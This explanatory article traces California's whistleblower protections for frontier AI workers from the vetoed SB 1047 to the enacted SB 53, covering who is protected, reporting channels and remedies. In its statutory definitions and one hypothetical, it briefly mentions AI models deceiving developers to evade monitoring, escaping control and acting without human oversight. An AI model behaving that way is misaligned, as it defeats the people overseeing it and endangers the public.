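# California's whistleblower protections for frontier AI workers, from SB 1047 to SB 53

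## Why AI workers needed protection, and how it was lost and then enacted

California protects certain employees of advanced AI companies from punishment when they report that their employer's work could lead to a catastrophe. The protection, found in the Labor Code from section 1107 onwards, became law through Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. Exactly a year earlier, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a broader AI safety bill with its own whistleblower clause, section 22607. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both bills.

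Whistleblower laws mostly work by forbidding employers to retaliate against workers who make reports, for example by dismissing or demoting them. The case for such a law in AI is that the companies building "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, hold most of the information about what those systems can do and how well the safeguards work. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on the bill, argued that most government bodies lack the expertise to evaluate these models without information from insiders.

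### What section 1102.5 left out

California already had a general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. FindLaw (2025) reproduces the text as of 1 January 2025, before SB 53. The law bars employers from retaliating against an employee who discloses information to a government or law enforcement agency, to a superior, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Employers also may not adopt a rule or policy that prevents such disclosures. An employee who turns out to be wrong is still protected, since the law requires only "reasonable cause to believe." Employees may also refuse to take part in illegal activity. Those who win in court can recover attorney's fees and a modest civil penalty in addition to other remedies.

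To be protected, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses a violation of a statute, rule or regulation, and much of what worries people about frontier AI violates none. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) gives the example of a company that releases a model without following the protocol in its own safety policy, which may be both dangerous and legal. Three advocacy groups that sponsored SB 53 (Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action) made the same point to the Senate Judiciary Committee. They argued that a safety hazard in an older industry probably breaks some existing regulation, so the worker who reports it is protected, while a worker who reports an equally serious hazard in an industry with hardly any regulation may have no protection.

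Section 1102.5 also has an exception for trade secrets, which could matter a lot at an AI company, where a worker's best evidence might be unpublished test results.

Section 1102.5 did not cover independent contractors, as a California appeals court explained in *Bennett v. Rancho California Water District* (2019). Shawn Bennett staffed an IT help desk for a water district under an agreement that classed him as a contractor. In June 2012 he told a supervisor that he was really an employee, and in August the district ended the agreement. A jury awarded him $794,000, but the appeals court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had excused Bennett from proving that he was an employee. A section 1102.5 claim requires that proof, under the common-law definition. Two state bodies had by then reached opposite conclusions about his status, one when he applied for unemployment benefits and the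 other when he applied for a pension.

Lawyers read the case to mean that the section does not protect independent contractors, according to Advocate's *The profound potency of Labor Code section 1102.5(b)*. A worker misclassified as a contractor can still win by proving employment in court, as Bennett was trying to do, but that offers little assurance to someone deciding whether to report something.

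### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

These gaps drew little public attention until May 2024. On 17 May, the news site Vox reported on the exit agreement OpenAI gave departing staff. According to the passage Willison (2024) quotes, it barred former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or later broke the terms could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which for many was probably worth millions of dollars.

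Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, but he conceded that the exit papers had allowed it to. "i did not know this was happening and i should have," he wrote, in a statement that appears in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), the company told former employees on 23 May that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also released most of them from their promise not to criticize the company, except where the agreement bound both sides. Although OpenAI never used the provision, the threat of losing their savings could still keep former employees quiet.

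Less than two weeks later, on 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former AI company employees published an open letter titled A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known researchers in the field, endorsed the letter. The signatories wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that concerned them were not yet regulated. SB 53's sponsors described the same legal gap a year later.

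They asked the companies for four commitments. A company would make no agreement that bars criticism over risk, and would not punish such criticism by withholding vested economic benefits, which was plainly a response to the OpenAI papers. It would set up an anonymous channel for raising concerns with its board, regulators and an independent expert body. It would allow open criticism as long as its trade secrets were protected. It would also not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed. The last two commitments go well beyond section 1102.5, which protects reports to officials and people inside the company but does not mention the press or the public.

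With no AI statute to invoke, some OpenAI whistleblowers turned to securities law. In a letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission of 1 July 2024, they alleged that OpenAI's agreements illegally restricted staff from speaking to regulators, and asked the commission to enforce its existing rules against such terms (ABC News, *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*). Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa took up the complaint on 1 August, asking Altman whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive language and how many employees since 2023 had asked the company for permission to disclose information to federal authorities (Grassley 2024).

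### SB 1047 and the veto

A bill that might have closed the gap was already moving through the Legislature. Wiener introduced SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, on 7 February 2024, so the trouble at OpenAI did not prompt it. LegiScan's *Votes* (2024) records that the Senate passed it 32–1 on 21 May, the same week as the dispute over the exit papers. The Assembly passed an amended version 48–16 on 28 August, and the Senate gave final approval 30–9 the next day, according to the article on the bill at Kris Yotam's wiki. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) shows that the bill reached Newsom on 9 September.

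Most of the bill concerned the companies' own conduct. Developers of the largest models would have had to keep the ability to shut their models down and submit safety plans to the state Attorney General, who could have held them liable for harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). A smaller part, the whistleblower clause, would have protected employees who told the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner that a developer was breaking the act's requirements, or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", the bill's term for mass-casualty or very costly harms, according to the official summary in the California Legislature's *SB 1047*. Section 1102.5 did not cover the second ground. A commentator in the National Law Review saw the clause as a notable step towards what the June signatories had wanted.

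Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill as a whole, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he mainly objected that the bill selected which models to cover by the cost and computing power of their training. He thought this could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large system. He wanted rules that were based on empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading and that could adapt as the technology changed.

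He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he said a California-only approach might be warranted if Congress did nothing.

Newsom did not mention the whistleblower clause when he explained his veto. His silence is little evidence that he approved of it, since a governor need not list the provisions he accepts in a bill he vetoes. His complaint about the bill's coverage applied indirectly to the clause, which covered the same large developers as the rest of the bill. But he gave no indication that protecting whistleblowers was itself a problem, so Wiener could bring the idea back without the liability and shutdown rules.

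### From SB 53's first drafts to its signature

Wiener did so in early 2025. SB 53 began as a much smaller bill than SB 1047, with two parts that each had a predecessor in the earlier bill. An early draft (LegiPlex, 2025) combines whistleblower protections with a consortium to plan "CalCompute", a public cloud computing cluster meant to give researchers and others outside the big companies access to computing power. The version of 27 March 2025, which the Senate Judiciary Committee considered on 8 April, still had only those two parts. It protected employees who reported a "critical risk" even if no one had broken a law.

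No opponent wrote to the committee in time for the hearing, and an earlier committee had approved the bill 13–0. SB 1047 had met far more opposition, but it had also required far more of the companies. The new bill mainly required them to provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, and its sponsors pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft already had internal processes of some kind. The sponsors also argued that broad non-disclosure agreements often block every disclosure that the law does not expressly protect, so a worker with a sincere safety concern might be unable to take it even to a government authority.

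In September 2024, around the time of the veto, Newsom called on a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. The group released a draft report in March 2025 and the final version on 17 June. The report takes no position on any particular bill, but one of its eight principles names whistleblower protections, alongside outside evaluations and public disclosure, as a key means of making the industry more transparent.

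Bommasani and colleagues were cautious about the details. They suggested that policymakers "may consider" protecting more than reports of lawbreaking, perhaps by borrowing good-faith reporting from cybersecurity. They called for clear reporting channels, both to help workers and to limit leaks of trade secrets or of information that someone could misuse. They left open whether to cover contractors, since wider coverage might bring more accountability but might also require companies to build extra channels and legal arrangements. In a footnote, they called enforcement and the interaction with non-disclosure agreements essential, but said they had deliberately left both out. That is a large omission, given that the subject first became public because of such an agreement.

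The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *AI Whistleblower Recommendations in CA's Working Group Report* welcomed the expert group's move beyond legal violations but criticised most of the rest. Its main objection was to the group's worry about the burden of covering contractors. The European Union's whistleblower directive already covers suppliers, shareholders, unpaid advisers and others who deal with a company professionally, and most of the AI companies in question comply with it in Europe, so the extra burden looks smaller than the group feared. The initiative also criticised the group for not discussing any right to go public when harm is imminent.

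The report led to bigger changes in the rest of the bill than in the whistleblower clause, whose central idea was already in the March text. On 9 July 2025 Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced amendments based on the group's recommendations. The largest AI companies would have to publish their safety protocols and report the most serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days. These duties became the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA), the part of SB 53 that regulates developers directly. The bill kept CalCompute and the whistleblower protections, which at that stage covered both employees and contractors. Amendments in September narrowed that coverage.

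The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as enacted, credits the expert group by name in its opening findings. One finding repeats the group's principle on whistleblowers almost word for word but omits the reference to third-party evaluations. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025).

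### Frontier developers and large frontier developers

SB 53 applies only to "frontier developers", meaning people or companies that have trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose training takes more than 10^26 computing operations, including the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. The law also covers a developer that has started training and intends to pass that threshold, so a company can have duties to its workers before the model is finished.

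A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, so a small laboratory inside a high-revenue corporate group counts as large. The ban on retaliation applies to every frontier developer, but some further duties apply only to large ones.

The March draft had instead set the threshold by cost, covering models trained with at least $100 million worth of computing power. Both thresholds measure scale, which Newsom had objected to in SB 1047, and his objection still applies. Bommasani and colleagues observed that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had been falling, so a fixed threshold will tend to miss models as capable as those it once covered. The California Legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller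 companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. It also told the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether the definitions need updating, but changing the threshold would take another act of the Legislature.

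## Who is protected and what they may report

SB 53's new protection covers only frontier developer employees whose duties include dealing with certain risks, and only when they report a very large danger or a breach of the TFAIA. SB 1047 covered more workers and a wider range of reports, as did SB 53 until Assembly floor amendments narrowed it on 5 September 2025.

### Employees, contractors and advisers

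The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have protected every employee, in any department, and it counted corporate officers as employees. It also counted contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers, but only if they were "involved with assessing, managing, or addressing the risk of critical harm" from the models the bill covered. The protections would have bound the developer's contractors as well as the developer, so a testing firm could not have punished its own staff for going to the state.

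SB 53's coverage was at first similar to SB 1047's. Its early drafts covered any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, according to the San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit news outlet. The July text also protected outside firms that help a developer assess or manage catastrophic risk, according to *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a 16 July hearing. A developer could not use a contract or policy to stop such a firm or its employees from taking concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority or the developer itself.

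SB 53, the enacted law, protects only a "covered employee", defined as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". SB 1047 used almost the same phrase in 2024 to extend protection to some contractors, but the 2025 law uses it to exclude many employees. SB 53's wording is also stricter, because fewer people are "responsible for" a company's safety work than are "involved with" it, the term SB 1047 used.

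A critical safety incident is any of four events:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves), and this leads to death, injury or property loss.
- A catastrophic risk comes to pass and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

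SB 53 contains this definition twice, but only the Labor Code version, which determines who is a covered employee, includes property loss from stolen weights. The TFAIA version determines what companies must report to the state. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, argues that anyone who works on information security is in some sense responsible for the risk of financial loss from stolen weights, so a court could read the Labor Code definition to include a large share of a laboratory's staff. A court could also limit it to the few safety team members who work on catastrophic risk. LawAI thinks the wording probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety, but expects that judges may have to decide.

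The act instructs courts to construe it liberally, which favours the wider reading. But the Legislature deliberately replaced "employee" with "covered employee", so it must have meant to exclude somebody. An engineer deciding whether to report something needs to know before any lawsuit whether the definition covers them. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls the definition "quite narrow" and predicts that the law's many qualifications will make lawsuits long and expensive.

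### How large a danger counts

Both bills protect reports of dangers that involve no violation of law, but only if the possible harm is very large. SB 1047 called this "critical harm", and SB 53 calls it "catastrophic risk".

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| People harmed | "Mass casualties", with no number | More than 100 killed or seriously injured | More than 50 killed or seriously injured |
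| Or financial damage | At least $500 million, for cyberattacks and other crimes | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | The model causes or materially enables their creation or use | The model gives expert-level help | The model gives expert-level help |
| Cyberattacks | On critical infrastructure, by the model or with its precise instructions | The model conducts or assists the attack | The model acts with no meaningful human oversight |
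| Other crimes | Serious crimes by a model under limited human oversight | Extortion, theft, or serious or violent felonies, with limited human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, with no meaningful human oversight |
| Escape from control | Not listed separately | Listed | Listed |
| Anything else | Other grave harms of comparable severity | Nothing | Nothing |

The September amendments broadened the law by halving the casualty threshold, but most of the other changes narrowed it. Under the July text, a worker could have reported that a model was likely to help criminals shut down a banking network. Under the enacted text, that danger counts only if the model would act without meaningful human oversight. LawAI concludes that the law excludes any cyberattack, murder or theft that a human directs, however large. That conclusion may be slightly too broad, because a person could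 start an attack and then leave the model to run it alone, but a worker could not be sure how a court would treat such a case.

The harm must also arise from a "single incident". The July text also included "scheme, or course of conduct", which would have covered a model that killed a few people at a time in many places. LawAI points out that hundreds of deaths through separate channels might now fall outside the definition. SB 1047 had no such limit and expressly included a series of cyberattacks.

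Both bills exclude harm from information that people could readily find elsewhere, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. SB 53 also excludes risk from "lawful activity of the federal government". The San Francisco Public Press warns that workers would have no protection if they raised concerns about an out-of-control system that a federal agency was using, and notes that the Defense Department had announced partnerships with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. The exclusion depends on where the risk comes from, so a worker could argue that the developer is responsible for a defect in the model even when an agency is using it. SB 53 also provides that a fall in the value of equity is not a loss of property, so a market crash after an AI accident could not push the damage over $1 billion.

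Both whistleblower clauses cover more models than the safety rules around them. SB 1047's clause applied to a danger from any AI model, including one too small for the bill's other requirements. SB 53's Labor Code definition refers to "foundation models", general-purpose models of any size, while the matching definition in the TFAIA refers only to frontier models. Wiener told an Assembly hearing on 11 September that the whistleblower protections would "apply to smaller models as well", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The employer still has to be a frontier developer.

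### What the worker has to believe

All three texts use section 1102.5's test of "reasonable cause to believe", but they differ in what the worker must reasonably believe. SB 1047 covered reports that a model posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, "even if the employer is not out of compliance with any law". The July version of SB 53 covered reports that the developer's activities posed a catastrophic risk. Under the enacted version, the worker must reasonably believe that a catastrophic risk from the developer's work creates a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety.

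The September wording requires the danger to be specific and substantial, in addition to the existing requirement that a catastrophic risk be "foreseeable and material". A researcher who finds that a new model is unusually good at evading its monitors might fairly call this an unreasonable risk, but would find it harder to say whether the danger is specific or could kill more than 50 people. LawAI expects this uncertainty to discourage reports, because the risks of AI are new and hard to quantify, and it notes that New York's whistleblower law covers serious danger to even one person.

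Business groups also objected to the phrase. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association said its terms were subjective and that researchers often disagree about what is risky. They wanted to keep the standard in existing law, which protects workers who report illegal conduct. That standard is clearer, but it would not protect the workers the bill was meant to cover, who see that lawful conduct could lead to a catastrophe.

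### Violations that any employee may report

SB 53 also helps employees outside its definition of "covered employee" by making more conduct illegal. Section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a violation of law, and that now includes violations of the TFAIA. The California Legislature made this explicit by writing that SB 53 does not limit section 1102.5, including these employees' right to report violations of SB 53.

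An employee in any department who has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken one of SB 53's rules can report it. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Every frontier developer must publish a basic report on each new frontier model, tell the state about critical safety incidents, and avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

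Four hypothetical workers illustrate how the laws differ. Each works for a large frontier developer that SB 1047 would also have covered, has reasonable cause for concern, and reports that concern to the Attorney General. One of them, a red-teamer who attacks a model to find its weaknesses, is a genuine independent contractor.

| Worker | Section 1102.5 alone | SB 1047 | SB 53 as enacted, together with section 1102.5 |
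|---|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluator who fears a lawful but catastrophic danger | No protection | Protection | Protection, as a covered employee, if the danger is specific and substantial |
| Product engineer with the same fear | No protection | Protection | Probably no protection |
| Contract red-teamer with the same fear | No protection | Protection | No protection |
| Product engineer who sees the company breaking its published safety framework | Usually no protection, since a company's own policy is not law | Protection, since the bill required developers to follow their safety protocols | Protection, through section 1102.5 |

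Bommasani and colleagues used the last worker's case to illustrate the gap in the old law. SB 53 closes the gap for that worker, but only at large frontier developers, because smaller ones don't need to have a framework. It is a little odd that a product engineer can safely report that the company skipped a step in its framework, but probably not that following the framework exactly will lead to a disaster.

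The engineer may still be protected if the company has publicly called the risk low and the engineer has evidence that its managers know otherwise. The report could then concern a misleading statement, which is a violation of the TFAIA. The act exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, so an honest disagreement about risk would not be enough.

The red-teamer's position is worse. LawAI suggests that a contractor who has long worked full-time for one company might persuade a court that they are really an employee, as Bennett tried to do against his water district.

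### Whether protection starts only after harm

The San Francisco Public Press reported that SB 53 protects employees only if the problem they report has already caused death or injury, or if they predict a disaster as large as the law requires. Its table comparing several laws lists reports made before harm occurs as "Not protected" under SB 53.

Under section 1107.1(a) of the Labor Code, a covered employee may report a danger that results from a catastrophic risk, and a risk is by definition something that may not have happened yet. The outlet mistook the four critical safety incidents, three of which require harm, for a list of what a worker may report. The Labor Code uses that list only to define who is a covered employee, and even there the employee's job concerns the risk of such incidents.

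In November 2025, the Public Press asked Wiener whether the law protects people who speak up before harm occurs. He answered, "I think it would be before or after," which is correct for covered employees. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which had supported an early draft, objected that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" and would have to prove how much damage was coming. The law requires reasonable cause rather than proof, but her complaint is similar to LawAI's more careful one that it is hard to judge whether a danger is large enough.

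Employees who are not covered have fewer ways to report a danger before it causes harm. They can report that the company hid a critical safety incident, but most events count as incidents only once someone has been harmed. The exception is a model deceiving its developer. These employees can also report breaches of the company's safety framework before anyone is hurt.

### The amendments of September 2025

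The change came shortly before the bill passed. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records that the Assembly amended the bill on 5 September and sent it back to committee, which approved it 12–1 on 11 September. The Assembly passed it 59–7 the next day, and the Senate agreed 29–8 on 13 September.

For its hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had a second analysis, *SB 53* (2025), with the same title as the July one. It warned that outside red-teamers and auditors would have no protection. It listed the removal of contractors among the ways the bill had become narrower, but not the limit on which employees qualify. At the hearing, Wiener told members that someone at an AI laboratory who saw a danger to the public should be able to speak without fear of retribution, and nobody asked him which employees the bill now covered.

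It remains unclear who wanted the limit or who proposed the new definition. Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, told the committee that the final amendments came out of negotiations with the Governor's administration and stakeholders. Wiener later told the San Francisco Public Press that he could not recall the details, and his office declined to name the people involved. His staff acknowledged talks with TechNet and said Anthropic had given "technical assistance".

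Sunny Gandhi, also of Encode, came closest to explaining it. He said AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about insiders who might reveal proprietary information, and Encode took their concern for trade secrets seriously. He also argued that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly.

SB 53 protects only reports to certain officials and to people inside the company, not leaks to the press, and the state may withhold those reports from the public. This weakens the trade-secret argument. A contractor who takes a test result to the Attorney General reveals no more than an employee who does the same. Gandhi's worry about the number of claims is more reasonable, since a wider law would probably bring more weak or self-interested ones, and each could take up a company's time and add to its legal fees. But the reasonable-cause test already screens out some of them.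 The Public Press found that federal whistleblower laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railways protect contractors as well as employees, and allow them to report hazards that break no law.

The Signals Network, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers and had backed an early draft, called the narrowing "concerning" and argued that the widest possible definition best protects whistleblowers and the public. LawAI thinks the narrower group will probably make better-informed reports, because its members manage these risks for a living. But it considers the loss of contractors a serious limitation, since frontier companies often rely on them for red-teaming and safety evaluations. This objection is strong even on the law's own logic, because if workers are chosen for their expertise in catastrophic risk, a contract red-teamer has a better claim to protection than many employees. The expert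 group had left the question of contractors open, so the Legislature could have covered or excluded them without departing from its advice.

### Which companies the threshold reaches

Section 1107.1 protects a safety evaluator only if the evaluator's employer is a frontier developer. On 26 January 2026, LawAI could find only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and counted only OpenAI as a large one. It did not include Anthropic, although Anthropic's letter supporting SB 53 had described the company as a developer the bill would govern.

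LawAI's count includes only what is publicly known, so the law may also cover companies missing from it. The California Legislature did not include computing power in the information a developer must publish about a new frontier model. Outsiders and employees without access to the training records may therefore misjudge which companies the law covers.

A single model trained with more than 10^26 operations makes a company a frontier developer. Its covered employees could then report dangers from its smaller models too, because the Labor Code's wording is broader. Other employees would gain less, because the TFAIA's rules on frameworks and misleading statements are about frontier models. A company whose models all stayed below the threshold would have no duties under SB 53, however capable those models were.

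SB 1047 would have had the same problem at first. It also set a threshold of 10^26 operations, along with a training cost above $100 million. But it required a state agency to update the computing threshold by regulation every year, starting by January 2027. The July version of SB 53 gave the Attorney General a similar power to redefine which developers were covered, but the September amendments removed it.

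## Where reports go and what retaliation costs a company

A covered employee who believes that a frontier developer's work could cause a catastrophe can report this to the Attorney General or a "federal authority", or internally to a superior or certain colleagues. SB 53 does not require employees to report internally before they go to the state.

### Officials, superiors and colleagues

Covered employees may use the whistleblower hotline that the Attorney General already runs under an older section of the Labor Code. According to LawAI, the office is supposed to refer each call to the appropriate government authority for review. It is unclear which authority that would be when a caller describes a dangerous model but no violation of law.

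SB 53 does not define "federal authority". LawAI thinks the term may exclude members of Congress, and says that no federal body has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. William Saunders, who had resigned from OpenAI, told a Senate hearing in September 2024 about the company's exit agreements. A current employee who took a safety concern to the same senators could not be sure that SB 53 would protect them.

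Inside the company, a covered employee may report to anyone with authority over them, or to another covered employee who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. Section 1102.5 does not require that colleague to be a covered employee. A safety researcher who reports a lawful but dangerous plan to a company lawyer might therefore lose protection if the lawyer has no responsibility for safety incidents. LawAI sees a benefit in the rule because it directs reports to the people best placed to judge them.

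Frontier developers also may not use a contract or policy to stop covered employees from making these reports, so a non-disclosure agreement cannot lawfully prevent a safety evaluator from reporting to the Attorney General. San Francisco Public Press' *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) points out that SB 53 does not mention equity clawbacks, which OpenAI threatened in its exit papers. Cancelling an employee's shares over a report to the Attorney General would probably still be retaliation, because section 1107.1 does not limit retaliation to particular kinds of punishment. But SB 53 does not stop a company from making departing staff choose between their equity and their freedom to criticise the company in public.

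Every frontier developer must tell covered employees about these rights, either by posting a notice in the workplace or by sending a written notice each year that the employee acknowledges. Unlike a posted notice, the yearly one could help workers who are unsure whether they are covered, since a company that sends one to an engineer would find it awkward to argue later that the engineer was not covered. SB 1047 would have required notice to every employee working on the models it covered.

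### The anonymous internal channel

Large frontier developers must also provide a "reasonable internal process" for covered employees to report anonymously. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, but it does not have to share a report with an officer or director accused of wrongdoing in it.

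Because of the quarterly reports, directors should learn about safety concerns even if managers would prefer to keep them quiet. But LawAI expects that companies will often be able to work out who wrote an anonymous report, especially if they open the channel only to a small group of covered employees, and SB 53 does not forbid them to try. The law also does not specify who should run the channel. If the company's own lawyers run it, they owe their duty to the company and not to the worker.

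LawAI also found that SB 53 sets a lower standard for using the channel than for protection against retaliation. An employee may use the channel in good faith, but is protected only if they had reasonable cause for their belief. Someone who sincerely reports a weak suspicion has therefore used the channel properly but has no claim under section 1107.1 if the company identifies and fires them.

SB 1047's reporting channel was wider in most respects. The bill would have required every developer of a covered model, whatever its revenue, to provide one and to open it to employees of contractors and subcontractors working on those models. Workers could have used it to report a violation of any law, or a failure to tell employees about known risks. Developers would have had to keep the reports and responses for at least seven years. SB 53 sets no such period, so a worker who sues years after making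 a report might find that the company no longer has it.

### What the Attorney General can do with a report

The Attorney General may pass a covered employee's report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Before doing so, the office must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The list does not include the risk to the worker. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must also send the Legislature and the Governor an annual summary of these reports, containing only anonymised, aggregated information to protect workers' confidentiality.

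The reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so a journalist or competitor cannot obtain one through a records request. This gives the worker some privacy, but LawAI notes that no rule guarantees anonymity or confidentiality to someone who reports to the state.

Under SB 1047, workers could have reported to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, the state official who enforces much of California's employment law. Either could have published a complaint or a summary of it if they thought this would serve the public interest, but only after removing confidential information and anything likely to endanger the public. SB 53 has no equivalent provision for publishing complaints, and it does not protect workers who go to the press or the public themselves, even when the danger is imminent.

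The lack of power to publish reports matters most when a report describes something dangerous but legal. LawAI observes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene then. SB 1047 would have made these cases rarer, because it would have prohibited developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An employee's warning about that risk could have given the Attorney General grounds to sue. Under SB 53, the Attorney General can forward the warning to other officials, but they may have no more power to stop the release.

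The office may also lack the specialist expertise to judge the reports it receives, and LawAI urges the state to acquire it. The lawyers Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that Attorney General Rob Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's new AI laws.

Companies send their own incident reports to the California Office of Emergency Services (OES), but covered employees cannot rely on section 1107.1 if they report a catastrophic risk there. LawAI finds this separation unusual. Any member of the public can tell OES about a critical safety incident, although the office only has to review reports from developers. Section 1102.5 would protect an employee who used that route if the report concerned a violation of law.

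Concerns about work for the federal government may be even harder to report. SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a developer's contract with a federal body, so secrecy terms in a defence contract might override a worker's protection. SB 1047 had a similar exception, but it covered only the safety rules, not the whistleblower clause.

### What a worker can win in court

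Suppose a company dismisses a safety evaluator a week after the evaluator reports a dangerous model to the Attorney General. If the evaluator sues, they must first show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal, even if it wasn't the main reason. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the evaluator anyway for legitimate reasons unrelated to the report. This standard is higher than the evaluator's, which matters because the company holds most of the evidence about its own motives.

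The evaluator can also ask for a court order before trial. The judge must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred, and must consider whether the company's conduct would deter other covered employees from speaking up. The order stays in force if the company appeals. It might put the evaluator back to work while the case continues, although the company could still dismiss them for unrelated conduct. Early relief could matter a great deal, given that Bennett was still in court seven years after the water district ended his contract.

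A court may award attorney's fees to an employee who wins. Section 1107.1 does not list damages, but it refers to civil actions and preserves remedies under other laws. LawAI reads it as entitling workers to damages.

Most of these remedies already existed for workers who reported illegal conduct, and SB 53 extends them to covered employees who report a danger that breaks no law. SB 1047 relied more on the state, and would have authorised the Attorney General to sue over any violation of the act, including retaliation, and to seek damages, punitive damages and legal costs. Workers could have asked for the same kind of early court order as under SB 53, but SB 1047's whistleblower clause did not shift the burden of proof or mention attorney's fees for the worker. SB 53 would probably have been better for a worker suing alone, though a worker whose case the Attorney General was willing to take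 might have preferred SB 1047.

### Fines for retaliation and for other violations

SB 53's civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation does not apply to retaliation. It applies when a large frontier developer violates the TFAIA by failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited false or misleading statement, failing to report a critical safety incident, or failing to follow its own safety framework. The whistleblower rules are separate provisions in the Labor Code. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. According to the San Francisco Public Press, an earlier version of the bill had allowed fines of $10 million for catastrophic incidents.

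SB 53 sets no fine of its own for retaliation. LawAI says the Labor Commissioner can impose the penalty in section 1102.5, up to $10,000 per violation. It seems uncertain whether that penalty applies when the worker reported a danger that broke no law, because SB 53 does not expressly extend it to the new protection.

A frontier developer counts as large if its annual revenue is above $500 million. For a company with $500 million in revenue, $10,000 is 0.002 percent of that revenue and $1 million is 0.2 percent. The same shares of a $100,000 salary would be $2 and $200.

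SB 1047's fines could have been far larger. The Attorney General could have sought up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30 percent for later ones. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and $30 million. But they would have applied only to violations that caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety.

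SB 1047 penalized retaliation separately, in section 22606(a)(2), using the section 1102.5 penalty. This provision applied only if the retaliation "would constitute a violation of the Labor Code", and punishing someone for reporting a danger that broke no law might not have qualified. An Attorney General could have argued that silencing a warning was itself an imminent threat to the public and deserved the larger fine, but the separate provision makes it unlikely that the Legislature intended this.

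| Violation | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliation against a worker | The section 1102.5 penalty, if the Labor Code also forbids the conduct | Up to $10,000 under section 1102.5, on LawAI's reading |
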